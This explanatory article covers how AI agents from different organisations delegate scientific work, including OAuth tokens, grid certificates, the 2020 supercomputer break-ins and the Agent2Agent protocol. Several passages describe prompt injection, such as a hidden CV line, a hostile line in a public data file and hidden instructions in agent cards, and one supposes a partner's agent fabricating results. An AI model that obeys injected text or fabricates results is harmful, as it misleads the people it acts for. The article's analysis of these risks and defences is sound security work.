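# How AI agents from different organisations work together in science, and how secure the shared systems are

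## What happens when one organisation's agent hands work to another's

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts on behalf of a person or another program. It may search a database, run code, send a message or start an experiment. Research groups first built agents that worked inside one laboratory, using that laboratory's instruments and accounts. The work now often involves several organisations, because one owns the data, another the predictive model and another the supercomputer.

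*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common language between agents and laboratory instruments, describes one such case, in which an AI system coordinated a search for organic laser materials across laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. The sites made and measured more than 1,000 candidate molecules and identified 21 top performers. Engineers had to build custom links between the sites, and those links do not work for a new laboratory that wants to join.

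### One request, three organisations

Suppose a university chemist wants a solvent for a new battery. Her planning agent has drawn up a list of 200 candidate molecules. To find out which would remain stable in contact with the electrodes, it sends the list to a property-prediction agent run by a company that sells such predictions. The company's model makes high-confidence predictions for 188 of the molecules. The other 12 appear unlike anything in its training data, so the property-prediction agent asks a simulation agent at a national laboratory to calculate their stability on a supercomputer.

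The simulation agent puts twelve jobs in the machine's queue. The next morning it returns the results to the property agent, which merges them with its own predictions and sends the combined table to the planner. The planner picks ten molecules for the chemist to make.

At each hand-over, the agent that gives the task is the client agent and the one that receives it is the remote agent. The property agent is a remote agent to the planner and a client agent to the simulation agent. The three form a delegation chain, a sequence of agents in which each passes on part of the task and perhaps part of its authority.

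Handing over the request would be simple inside the university, because the planner runs under the chemist's account and every university system checks that account against the same directory. A set of systems governed by one organisation's identity and access rules is called a trust domain. The request crosses from one trust domain to another twice on its way to the supercomputer, and four things have to go with it each time.

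| | University to company | Company to national laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The company must establish that the planner belongs to a paying customer | The laboratory must establish who is asking: the company, the university or the chemist |
| Permission | A contract covers the predictions | Somebody's allocation of computing time must cover twelve jobs |
| Data | 200 unpublished structures leave the university | Twelve of them reach an organisation that the chemist may never have dealt with |
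| Trust | The planner acts on predictions that nobody at the university can recompute | The laboratory starts jobs at the request of a program whose instructions began elsewhere |

The company and the university at least have a contract with each other, but the laboratory has to decide about a chemist it deals with only through the company's software.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The planner's principal is the chemist, and the simulation agent's is the laboratory. The property agent's principal is harder to identify because the company runs the agent and is responsible for it, but the agent is also acting for the chemist on these twelve jobs. The laboratory may want to treat the company and the chemist differently.

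Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorisation means deciding what they are allowed to do. The laboratory can authenticate a request from the company's agent and still refuse it because the company has no computing time. A credential is anything that proves identity or grants access, such as a password, key, certificate or token. A token is a string of characters that a server issues to a program, which the program sends with each request.

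Most of the relevant tokens are bearer tokens, which, like cinema tickets, work for whoever holds them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard that defines them, gives every holder the same powers without requiring proof that they possess a secret key.

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. A sensible scope for the property agent would let it submit simulation jobs and read their results, but not delete files or open other groups' projects. Delegation means giving another party some of one's authority to act on one's behalf. The chemist delegates to the planner when she starts it. Whether she has also delegated anything to the property agent depends on how the three organisations set up their logins, and she may not know.

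### How OAuth lends access without a password

The usual way to issue tokens on the web is OAuth, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical rules. Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's data typically asked for that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, often as readable text, and it gained far more access than it needed. The owner could block one application only by changing the password, which blocked all the others too. A break-in at any application exposed everything the password protected.

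Suppose the chemist has computing time at the national laboratory, and the property agent needs some of it for the twelve jobs. With OAuth, the exchange works as follows.

1. The property agent sends the chemist's browser to the laboratory's login server (the "authorization server" in the standard) with a request for a particular scope, here submitting jobs and reading their results.
2. The chemist logs in there and approves the request. Her password goes to the laboratory and nowhere else.
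3. The login server sends her browser back to the company with a temporary code.
4. The property agent proves its own identity to the login server, hands over the code and receives an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to each job request. The laboratory's job service checks the token and, if it is valid for that action, runs the job.

The code in step 3 lets the login server send the token straight to the agent instead of through the browser, where other software might read it. Access tokens are short-lived. The sample token in the standard by Jones and Hardt lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. A second credential, the refresh token, lets the agent fetch a new access token without involving the chemist again.

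*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft revision from October 2026, keeps this flow and drops an older option in which the application collected the password itself and traded it for a token. It also explains that the login server applies its access policies only when it creates a token. After that, the job service needs only to check that the token is valid. This saves work, but if the laboratory withdraws the chemist's allocation at noon, a token issued at 11:55 may keep working until nearly one o'clock, unless the job service checks each incoming token with the login server.

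OAuth can also leave the chemist out of the record when an agent works unattended. Steps 1 and 2 need a person at a browser, but the property agent may find its twelve difficult molecules at three in the morning. For unattended programs, OAuth has a shorter route called the client credentials grant, in which the agent presents its own credentials and receives a token for access that the organisations arranged beforehand. The laboratory then sees a request from the company, without the chemist's name unless the company passes it on in some other way.

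IETF's *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (2026) describes nearly the same chain, in which an agent in one domain calls an agent in a second, which reaches a server in a third. According to the draft, existing OAuth mechanisms are designed for either a single domain or parties that have already set up a relationship. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper with no official standing, and it proposes its own remedy, but its description of the problem fits the example well.

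### Why agents need shared standards

Permission is of little use if the two agents cannot exchange messages. Without a common standard, each agent needs a separate connector for each tool, so N agents and M tools need N × M connectors. With a standard, each agent and each tool needs only one, for a total of N + M. Twenty agents and fifty tools therefore need 1,000 connectors without a standard and 70 with one. Two agents and two tools need four either way, which is one reason small projects can do without standards for so long.

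The A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley, runs 28 devices of 16 types, and Zhu and colleagues report that each type required a hand-coded adapter. A second laboratory with the same instruments but different control software would have to write its own 16 adapters.

The arithmetic holds only if people settle on one standard or a few. Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, compared eight competing schemes and found that none worked with the others. They doubted that translation software could connect the schemes for long, because it breaks when either side changes and gives attackers another target. They also opposed imposing a single protocol, and argued for a small common core built from existing web standards.

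The field has since consolidated somewhat. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into Google's Agent2Agent in August 2025. A year later, Agent2Agent moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body under the Linux Foundation that also hosts the Model Context Protocol.

Those two protocols serve different purposes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. The property agent might use it to query the company's own database of molecules. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent find another, hand it a task and collect the result. The planner would use A2A to reach the property agent, which would use it to reach the laboratory.

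Calling a tool and handing work to an agent differ in how much the caller can see. A tool takes a defined input and returns a defined output. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the client receives a description of the agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but nothing about the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. So the property agent can call a national laboratory without telling the planner. This opacity appeals to companies with trade secrets, but it gives a chemist with unpublished structures a reason to check the contract.

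In practice, the distinction between agents and tools is not always clear. According to the A2A project's documentation, an agent could offer some of its simpler skills through MCP, and a property agent that takes one molecule and returns one number is hard to distinguish from a tool.

Both protocols have wide support, though the published figures measure different things. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists more than 150 organisations that back A2A, a figure that is little guide to traffic. The production uses it lists are in phones, cloud platforms, finance, supply chains and company IT, with none in a research laboratory.

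Programs were handing tasks to one another long before language models existed. In the contract-net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager program announces a task, other programs bid for it, and the manager awards it to one of them. In FIPA-ACL, a message language that the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents developed from the late 1990s, each message has a label stating its purpose, such as request, propose, refuse or inform. Those earlier agents mostly followed fixed rules, as Sharma and colleagues point out, but agents built on language models can work from free text.

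A shared standard reduces the number of connectors but not the number of trust decisions. If thirty outside agents can reach the simulation agent through one interface, the laboratory still has to decide what each of them may do.

### The thief, the dishonest partner and the misled agent

How those decisions can go wrong depends on who the adversary is. An outsider may steal a credential. For example, the property agent's access token might end up in a log file that the company failed to protect. Anyone who copies the token can submit jobs to the laboratory until it expires, because the job service cannot distinguish the copy from the original. Jones and Hardt also warn that an attacker may take a token meant for one service, such as the job queue, and use it at another that wrongly accepts it, such as the laboratory's data archive. Giving tokens short lifetimes and narrow scopes limits the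 damage. Tying each token to a secret key is a stronger defence, because a thief would then need the key as well as the token.

If the company in the example were dishonest, it could cheat the chemist while passing every login check, because it holds a valid token. It could run its own calculations on her allocation, keep her 200 structures for its own research, or make up the twelve missing results without contacting the laboratory. A narrow scope makes the first of these harder. OAuth can't prevent the other two, because it controls only access to the laboratory's machines, not what the company does with data it already holds or whether its answers are true.

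An agent can also do an attacker's work when every organisation involved is honest. *The Confused Deputy*, by Norm Hardy, describes the classic case, which predates AI. A compiler (a program that translates users' code) destroyed billing records at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it. The compiler had some authority of its own and some from its user, and had no way to separate them.

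A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone else can use to do things they aren't authorised to do themselves. The simulation agent would be one if it could write anywhere in the laboratory's storage and accepted any destination folder that the property agent named. Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own authority over the file. The simulation agent comes close to that if it writes only where the caller's token allows.

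Language models make the problem harder to fix. In prompt injection, a model follows text as an instruction when it should have treated it as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Database software can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever prevent the attack completely. Research on defences gives his view some support. In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which attackers who adapted their text to the defence got past eight different defences about half the time.

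In the chemist's case, someone with no account at any of the three organisations might have written the hostile line into a public data file that the property agent consults about the twelve odd molecules. If the property agent copies the line into its request, the simulation agent receives it from a partner with a valid login, and authentication doesn't show where the line originally came from.

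David C therefore puts more weight on limiting what a misled agent can do, and cites a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes somebody's information, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the property agent would hold no token for the supercomputer while it reads a stranger's file. The company would have to split the agent into one program that reads and another that submits jobs, and restrict what the first can pass to the second.

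## Grid certificates and the 2020 break-ins at European supercomputers

Long before language models, scientists sent programs to run on their behalf at other institutions. In grid computing, universities and laboratories pool their clusters so that a researcher at one can run jobs at many. Particle physicists needed this most, because no single centre could store and process all the data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. While a physicist slept, her job might start on a cluster in Italy, read its input from a server in Germany and write its results in France. Each site had to establish whose job it was, as the national laboratory must when the property agent sends it a request.

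### How a proxy certificate carries authority

Many grids used the Grid Security Infrastructure (GSI), part of the free Globus Toolkit software package. GSI relies on key pairs. A user keeps the private key secret and shares the matching public key, which others can use to check the user's signatures but not to forge them. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person. The grid's sites agree on which certificate authorities they trust to issue certificates, and a user's certificate typically lasts about a year.

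GSI gives each job a proxy certificate so that the physicist doesn't have to copy her private key to every machine that runs her jobs. Any machine with that key could impersonate her for the rest of the year. The standard for proxy certificates, RFC 3820 (*X.509 Proxy Certificate Profile*, Tuecke, 2004), lets either a user's ordinary certificate or another proxy sign a new one.

1. The physicist's software makes a new key pair and writes a short-lived certificate for it, in her name with an extra element added.
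2. She types a passphrase to unlock her long-lived private key, and the software signs the proxy with it. The long-lived key stays on her own computer.
3. When she submits a job, the receiving site makes a key pair of its own and sends her software the public half. The software signs a second proxy for that key, using the private key of the first, so no private key crosses the network.
4. The job shows the whole chain of certificates to the storage server. The server checks each signature back to the certificate authority, checks that nothing in the chain has expired, and makes the job prove that it holds the last private key.
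5. If the job has to start another job elsewhere, it repeats step 3 and signs a third proxy.

The toolkit's proxies lasted 12 hours by default. Some jobs ran longer, so users could store a proxy lasting about a week with a service called MyProxy, which issued new short-lived ones while a job ran.

A proxy is safer than a bearer token on the network, because an eavesdropper who copies the certificate still lacks the private key, but it is not much safer on disk. A job can't type a passphrase, so the proxy's private key is usually stored unencrypted in the same file as the certificate. An intruder who copies that file can act as the physicist until the proxy expires, usually with all her rights, because most users didn't apply the restrictions that the standard allows. Signing further proxies doesn't extend the intruder's access, because servers reject a chain in which any certificate has expired.

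Someone who steals the long-lived key and its passphrase can sign new proxies until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it, which could take a year. A stolen proxy lasts only 12 hours.

### SSH keys and their weaknesses

Most supercomputer users instead logged in with SSH (Secure Shell), which opens a command line on a remote machine. SSH also uses key pairs, but normally without certificate authorities. The user puts her public key on every machine she wants to reach and keeps the private key on her own computer. The same private key can open accounts in several countries.

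These keys have no expiry date, as Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues (2020) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) point out in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*. A passphrase can protect the private key, but the program that makes the keys accepts an empty one, and the supercomputer's administrators cannot tell whether a user has left it empty. James Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response to the 2020 break-ins, adds in a talk about them, *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* (2026), that administrators may not know which computer holds the private key.

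The incident team at EGI, a federation that coordinates much of Europe's grid computing, had already recorded repeated cases of stolen SSH credentials in 2009 and 2010. According to EGI slides, stolen or weak SSH credentials caused the large majority of incidents, and the team had no power to make sites adopt two-factor login. Other EGI slides state that such thefts usually affect several sites and can spread quickly through a research community.

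### May 2020

On 11 May 2020 Edinburgh took ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, offline. Its manufacturer, Cray/HPE, had found traces of an exploit that another site had warned it about, according to the *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020). Davenport says the warning came from the Jülich centre in Germany and passed through Cray's German and British offices. ARCHER stayed offline until 21 May.

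Other centres closed their machines within days. bwHPC's *IT security incident*, a notice to users in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, lists bwUniCluster 2.0, ForHLR II, JUSTUS, BinAC and Hawk as unavailable. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich disconnected its machines from the network but kept them running jobs. SecurityWeek also names three systems at Jülich among the targets, and Duo's *Stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks* adds Taurus in Dresden. The security company ESET (2020) reported that the Swiss national centre had confirmed illegal access and shut out external users.

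Some sites took precautions without finding an intruder. The operators of Isambard, a British regional machine, took it offline but found no evidence of unauthorised access, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). The Flemish centres had also seen nothing abnormal, but they revoked every SSH key that users had uploaded before 20 May, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020).

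Buchmüller and colleagues found that the attackers got in everywhere by logging in over SSH with credentials stolen from a legitimate user. An ordinary account can't normally read other people's keys, so the attackers exploited a software flaw to gain administrator rights, and left behind a small program that would restore those rights whenever they came back. They then collected anything that might give them further access, including private keys, password hashes, databases from password managers and configuration files containing passwords. They used private keys without a passphrase straight away, and may have tried to crack the passphrases on others.

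The attackers also needed to know where the stolen keys would work. Buchmüller (2020), in slides with the same title as the paper, describes how they searched login records, command histories and SSH settings for more targets. SSH keeps a list of the machines a user has visited, and often a second file with the username and key for each. Davenport describes these two files as just what an attacker would hope to find.

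The University of Bath had a small machine, Balena, with 400 users and 3,000 processor cores, compared with ARCHER's 120,000. The university heard about the trouble at ARCHER late on 11 May. By the night of 12 May, its staff had found that someone had entered Balena through a user's account at another centre. On the afternoon of 13 May, they concluded that the machine was compromised and took it offline. Meanwhile, their warnings to users and colleagues were going into spam folders. Davenport explains that British researchers typically start on a university machine and move up to larger ones, and that heavy users get accounts on as many machines as they can.

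When researchers have accounts at many sites, each site's security therefore depends on the others. Even if Bath secured its own system carefully, an intruder who found a Bath user's key in Edinburgh could still log in to Balena.

The attackers abused SSH logins, not proxy certificates, and no AI agent took part in the break-ins. External workflow servers, which sent jobs to the supercomputers automatically, were the closest equivalent to the chemist's planner. Buchmüller and colleagues report that the attackers had compromised some of these servers, along with users' laptops and workstations.

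### What the attackers wanted

Early press coverage said the motive was cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation. EGI's incident team had found mining at academic data centres. Its advisory, quoted in Duo's *Supercomputer sites still struggling after attacks*, describes attackers who moved between victims with stolen SSH credentials and used the machines to mine Monero, a currency that is hard to trace. In at least one case the mining ran only at night to avoid detection. The victims were in China, Europe and North America, though EGI (2020) said on 20 May that it had no evidence of harm to its own federation's data centres.

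The same advisory covered a second incident, in which the attackers used a backdoor and a program for deleting log entries but did no mining. According to Cado Security's summary, *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), they logged in from compromised networks in Kraków, Shanghai and the China Science and Technology Network. The attackers had broken into those networks as well, so the addresses are little help in identifying them.

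Most of the centres that closed in May seem to have been part of the second incident. Edinburgh said reports linking ARCHER to mining were wrong, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Buchmüller and colleagues found no mining software on most of the affected systems. LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, argues in the centre's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) that his staff would have noticed the jump in power consumption from mining. He also doubts that the attackers wanted research on Covid-19, since LRZ had no major projects on it when the first intrusions happened and scientists publish such results anyway. He had seen no evidence for the suspicion that China was responsible.

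In *A wild Kobalos appears* (2021), M.Léveillé and Sanmillan of ESET report that CERN's security team and others had identified three campaigns against supercomputers between late 2019 and mid-2020. The earliest used Kobalos, a backdoor that the attackers often hid inside a machine's SSH server. On most of the Kobalos machines that were investigated, the attackers had also replaced the program users run to log in to other machines with one that recorded their passwords. The other two campaigns were the mining attacks and the more widespread backdoor attacks. The three campaigns used different tools, but some internet addresses appeared in more than one. After months of work, the investigators could not tell whether one group was behind all three.

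Accounts also differ on how the attackers gained administrator rights. Buchmüller's slides describe two exploits, recovered from two systems, that seemed to derive from published demonstrations of known flaws. Davenport thinks the attackers used a previously unreported flaw, and said in June 2026 that people without access to classified information still didn't know what it was. Both could be right, because Buchmüller suspected that the attackers had a collection of exploits that was kept up to date.

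It is not publicly known who broke in, what they wanted or whether they copied any research. LRZ found no sign that they had read or altered ordinary users' data. But the attackers had deleted log entries, and M.Léveillé and Sanmillan say most of the supercomputer centres were poorly prepared to trace what an intruder had done, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### New keys and second factors

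ARCHER's operators replaced every password and SSH key, restored its local file systems to their state before the break-in, and began requiring both a password and a key at login. Users' self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mostly because everyone had to reset their credentials. LRZ planned to open its systems again only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when its staff could watch them more closely.

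The centres disagreed about which credential to distrust. The computing centre in Göttingen, GWDG (2020), switched off password logins and kept keys. When KIT reopened in mid-June, it accepted passwords but not keys. Automated workflows can't use a login designed for a person at a keyboard, so they could no longer reach KIT's supercomputers, as KIT (2020) acknowledged.

KIT solved this within weeks by adding two-factor login and splitting SSH keys into two kinds. Users now had to register their keys through a central website, where the operators could set expiry dates for them.

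| | Interactive key | Command key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended user | A person | An automated workflow |
| Permitted commands | Any | One |
| One-time code | Needed, at most once an hour | Not needed |
| Permitted origin | Unrestricted | One internet address or a small range |
| Administrator's approval | Not needed | Needed |
| Lifetime | Six months | One month |

A command key would suit the property agent at three in the morning, and it works much like a token with a narrow scope. A thief who copied the key could not use it from another network, and an attacker who controlled the workflow server could use it only to run the one permitted command.

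### From certificates to tokens

Research grids had started to replace proxy certificates before the 2020 break-ins, because users found certificates troublesome to obtain and renew, and few programmers outside science knew how to handle proxies. Most of the web had meanwhile settled on OAuth. The Globus team at the University of Chicago ended support for its toolkit in 2018 and directed users to a hosted service with an OAuth-based login system, Globus Auth.

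A proxy identifies the physicist to a storage server, which looks up what she may do. From 2017, the American SciTokens project developed tokens that specify the permitted action, such as reading one folder, so a stolen token can be used only to read that folder. But they are bearer tokens, and a job can't sign a new one for the next job, as it could with a proxy. The job has to get the new token from a token server, for instance through token exchange, in which the server swaps one token for another.

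Supercomputer centres have been adopting parts of the same technology. Buchmüller's plans for HoreKa, a KIT machine due in early 2021, required two-factor login for its notebook and software-testing servers. Users would log in through OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth.

The Open Science Grid, which links clusters at American universities and laboratories, dropped GSI from its software in 2022. The Large Hadron Collider's grid has moved more slowly, although its operators agreed on a common token format in 2019. In 2025 its sites widely accepted tokens for submitting jobs, but many data transfers and much of the physicists' own work still depended on certificates, so the operators had to run both systems.

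## Agent2Agent: how a task passes between agents

A2A sends tasks over ordinary web connections and uses only the kinds of tokens, keys and certificates that websites and research grids already use. Google released it on 9 April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) lists the reuse of existing standards as one of the protocol's five design principles. Another is support for tasks that take hours or days, which suits jobs waiting in a supercomputer queue.

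Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the foundation promised to keep it neutral between vendors (Linux Foundation, 2025). Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026, after the protocol merged with IBM's and before it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. It changed so many names and formats that software written for version 0.3 could not read its messages, according to Ghumare, although developers can make an agent accept both. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026, with 1.1 close to release.

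### Finding the property agent

The planner must first find out where the property agent is and what it accepts. Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every remote agent to provide this information in an Agent Card, a plain-text file in JSON format, which gives each piece of information a named field. The card is usually at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the company's web domain, so a planner that knows the domain can fetch it without prior arrangement. Otherwise, the planner can search a registry, or the university's staff can give it the card's address. A2A does not define a standard registry, so each organisation has to choose which registries to trust.

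The property agent's card might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry | Required? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `name` | Solvent Property Agent | Yes |
| `description` | Predicts properties of small organic molecules | Yes |
| `version` | 2.3.0 | Yes |
| `supportedInterfaces` | One address on the company's domain, for A2A 1.0 | Yes |
| `capabilities` | Streaming and push notifications | Yes |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | JSON in, JSON out | Yes |
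| `skills` | "Electrode stability": predicts whether a solvent breaks down at a battery's electrodes | Yes |
| `provider` | The company's name and website | No |
| `securitySchemes` | OAuth 2.0, with the address of the company's login server | No |
| `securityRequirements` | A token with the scope `predict` | No |
| `signatures` | The company's digital signature | No |

A valid card can therefore omit the agent's operator, the login method and the signature. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference guide to the same data format, also marks these fields as optional.

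Each skill has a name, a description and tags, but no formal definition. A skill called "electrode stability" might return a voltage range at one company and a yes or no at another. The planner's language model has to judge from the description whether the skill is what the chemist needs.

The card is normally public, while the address that accepts tasks requires a login. Ghumare warns developers not to put both behind the same login, because new clients could not discover the agent. A company that wants to keep some skills private can offer an extended card, which clients can fetch only after logging in.

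### Logging in

A card can declare five types of login:

- An API key is a fixed string that the company issues to a customer.
- HTTP authentication puts a password or a bearer token in the header of each request.
- OAuth 2.0 issues tokens with a limited scope and lifetime.
- OpenID Connect adds information about the user's identity to OAuth.
- Mutual TLS makes both ends present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys.

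The five methods differ in what a thief can do with a stolen credential. Anyone who copies an API key can use it until the company cancels it, but a copied certificate is useless without its private key, as with the grid's proxy certificates. The protocol allows all five methods, and the company chooses which to use.

The card specifies which type of credential the planner must present but does not supply one. The university has to get the credential separately, perhaps when it signs the contract. Getting permission to use an agent could therefore take weeks, even if the planner finds a suitable one in seconds.

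The planner attaches its credential to every request, and the company must check it each time. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that the remote agent then decides what the client may do. A card can set separate requirements for each skill, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The company could accept the scope `predict` for ordinary predictions and require a different one for anything that uses a supercomputer.

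A2A messages have no standard field for identifying the person who started a request. Each message has a role, either "user" or "agent", but "user" only means that the message came from the client. When the property agent calls the simulation agent, the "user" is the company's program. The laboratory learns who the chemist is only if the company adds her name or the token identifies her.

### The first message and the task

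The planner's first message has two parts: a written request and a data file with the 200 structures. A part can also be a link to a file stored elsewhere. The property agent may answer a simple question directly, but for a longer job it creates a task and returns an identifier for it.

It can also return a context identifier, which groups related tasks. If the chemist wants the same solvents tested at a higher temperature next week, the planner can start a new task in the same context, and the property agent can draw on the earlier conversation. A hostile line from the first task might then influence the model during the second.

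The task is always in one of these states:

| State | In the chemist's case |
| --- | --- |
| Submitted | The property agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | It is making predictions |
| Input required | It needs to know the battery's voltage |
| Auth required | It needs access to the laboratory's supercomputer |
| Completed | The table of results is ready |
| Failed | An error has ended the task |
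| Cancelled | The planner asked it to stop, and it did |
| Rejected | It has declined the task |

A ninth value, "unspecified", means the task's state is unknown. The task pauses in the two "required" states. If the property agent needs the voltage, it asks in a message attached to the task, and the planner replies using the same task identifier. The completed, failed, cancelled and rejected states are final, so the planner has to start a new task to get a correction.

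When a task is cancelled, the property agent should try to stop its own work, but the specification does not require it to cancel tasks it has given to other agents. Unless the company's developers have made it do so, the twelve jobs could keep using the laboratory's computing time.

### When a task needs someone's permission

Suppose the twelve jobs have to run on the chemist's own allocation at the national laboratory. The property agent has no token for that allocation, so it changes the task's state to "auth required" and explains what it needs. The planner shows the explanation to the chemist, who logs in at the laboratory and approves the request. The laboratory's login server then issues a token to the property agent, which can continue without another message from the planner.

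The token never passes through the planner. This is the default in A2A, because every agent along the way could read a credential sent inside the messages. Agents can still agree to send credentials that way, in which case the specification recommends encrypting any sensitive information in each credential and tying the credential to the agent that asked for it, so that no other agent can use it.

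Requests for permission can also travel up a chain. If the simulation agent needs a person to approve twelve expensive jobs, it pauses its task for the property agent. The property agent then pauses its own task for the planner, and the planner asks the chemist. She would decide based on how the company's agent described the laboratory's request.

Ghumare stresses that the pause itself grants no permission, and that an agent must not assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task. An ordinary token may not enforce that rule. If its scope is "submit jobs" and it lasts an hour, the property agent could use it to submit a thirteenth job that the chemist never approved.

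### Following the work and collecting the results

By default, the planner's first call stays open until the task finishes or pauses, which could mean waiting all night for the supercomputer. The planner can instead ask for an immediate reply and follow the task in one of three ways.

- With polling, it asks for the task's state at intervals. This works even behind a firewall that blocks all incoming connections.
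- With streaming, it keeps a connection open, and the property agent reports each change as it happens. A planner that loses the connection can reconnect, but may have missed some messages.
- With push notifications, it gives the property agent a web address to call when the task changes.

Push notifications suit an overnight job, but they require the property agent to also prove its identity to the planner. The planner gives the property agent a token, which it must attach to each notification and the planner must check. A thief who copied the token from the company's systems could send the planner a false notice that the task had failed. The specification recommends a separate token for each notification address, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one.

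Push notifications could also turn the property agent into a confused deputy, because the client chooses the address they go to. A hostile client might name a machine inside the company's network that outsiders can't reach, and the property agent would call it for the client. The specification recommends that agents refuse private network addresses. It also lets an agent stop sending notifications after several fail, so a careful planner still polls occasionally.

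The finished table reaches the planner as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. Large artifacts can arrive in pieces. The specification advises against sending results as ordinary messages, because agents don't have to store those.

An artifact must have an identifier and some content, but it doesn't need a record of how the agent produced it. The 188 predictions and the 12 simulation results could therefore look the same in the table. The company could label them using an extension, which is an optional addition to the protocol. One example in the specification uses an extension to attach a list of sources to a summary about climate change. The planner would still have to trust the company's labels, and AGNTCY cites A2A's guidance that developers should treat extension data from outsiders as untrusted.

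### What neither agent can see

The planner and the property agent can't see each other's reasoning, memory or tools, so the property agent can call a laboratory without telling the planner. A2A's designers call this opaque execution.

Besides protecting trade secrets, opacity preserves each agent's autonomy, according to O'Reilly's guide to the protocol. The company can replace its model without asking customers to change their software. The chemist's planner can also get a prediction without revealing the rest of her research plan.

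The drawback of this opacity is that each side has to trust a system it can't inspect, as the security company Zenity points out in its guide *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*. If a malicious line in a data file misleads the property agent, the planner may see only the usual task states and a plausible table. Opacity also makes research harder to reproduce, because the company might change its model between two tasks and A2A gives the planner no independent way to detect the change. The agent's card has a version number, but the company decides when to update it.

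Tracing a problem afterwards is difficult for a similar reason. The company gives the planner's task one identifier, and the laboratory gives the company's task another. Unless the company passes its identifier to the laboratory, only the company's records connect the two. If those records are missing, the university and the laboratory may not be able to tell which request led to which job.

### What a signed card proves

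A signature lets the planner check that nobody has altered the card since the company signed it. The same JSON fields can appear in a different order or with different spacing, so the company first converts the card to a standard form, leaving out the signature field, and then signs the result with its private key. The planner converts the card it received in the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the agent's address has changed.

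This defeats an attack that Ghumare describes and the security company Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing. The attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so clients send their tasks to the attacker.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". A signature verifies a company's identity only if the planner has an independent reason to connect the key with that company. A signature can include the web address of its own public key, so an impostor could sign a false card, link to their own key and pass the check. AGNTCY claims only that a signature lets a client confirm that a card came from the domain it names. Even for that, the planner has to check that the key belongs to the domain, or use a list of keys it already trusts.

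Even then, Ghumare argues, the university has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. Several projects, including SAGA, ANP and InterSAGE, try to establish who can vouch for an unknown agent.

A signed card can still be false or unsafe. The company could sign a card that exaggerates its model's accuracy. Ghumare also mentions cards whose descriptions or sample prompts contain hidden hostile instructions that the client's language model may obey. A signature does not protect the client if the signer wrote those instructions.

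### Requirements, recommendations and options

The specification marks its rules with keywords common in internet standards. MUST means an agent has to follow the rule to comply. SHOULD means developers need a good reason to ignore the rule, and MAY means they can choose whether to follow it.

| | MUST | SHOULD | MAY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connection | Encrypt it in production use | Client checks the server's certificate | |
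| Agent Card | Remote agent makes one available | Client verifies a signature before trusting it | Company signs it |
| Access | Remote agent checks identity and permission for every request | Remote agent logs failed logins and limits the rate of requests | Remote agent bases permission on the user, project or organisation |
| Credentials | Treat them as secrets | Replace them regularly and have a way to revoke them | |
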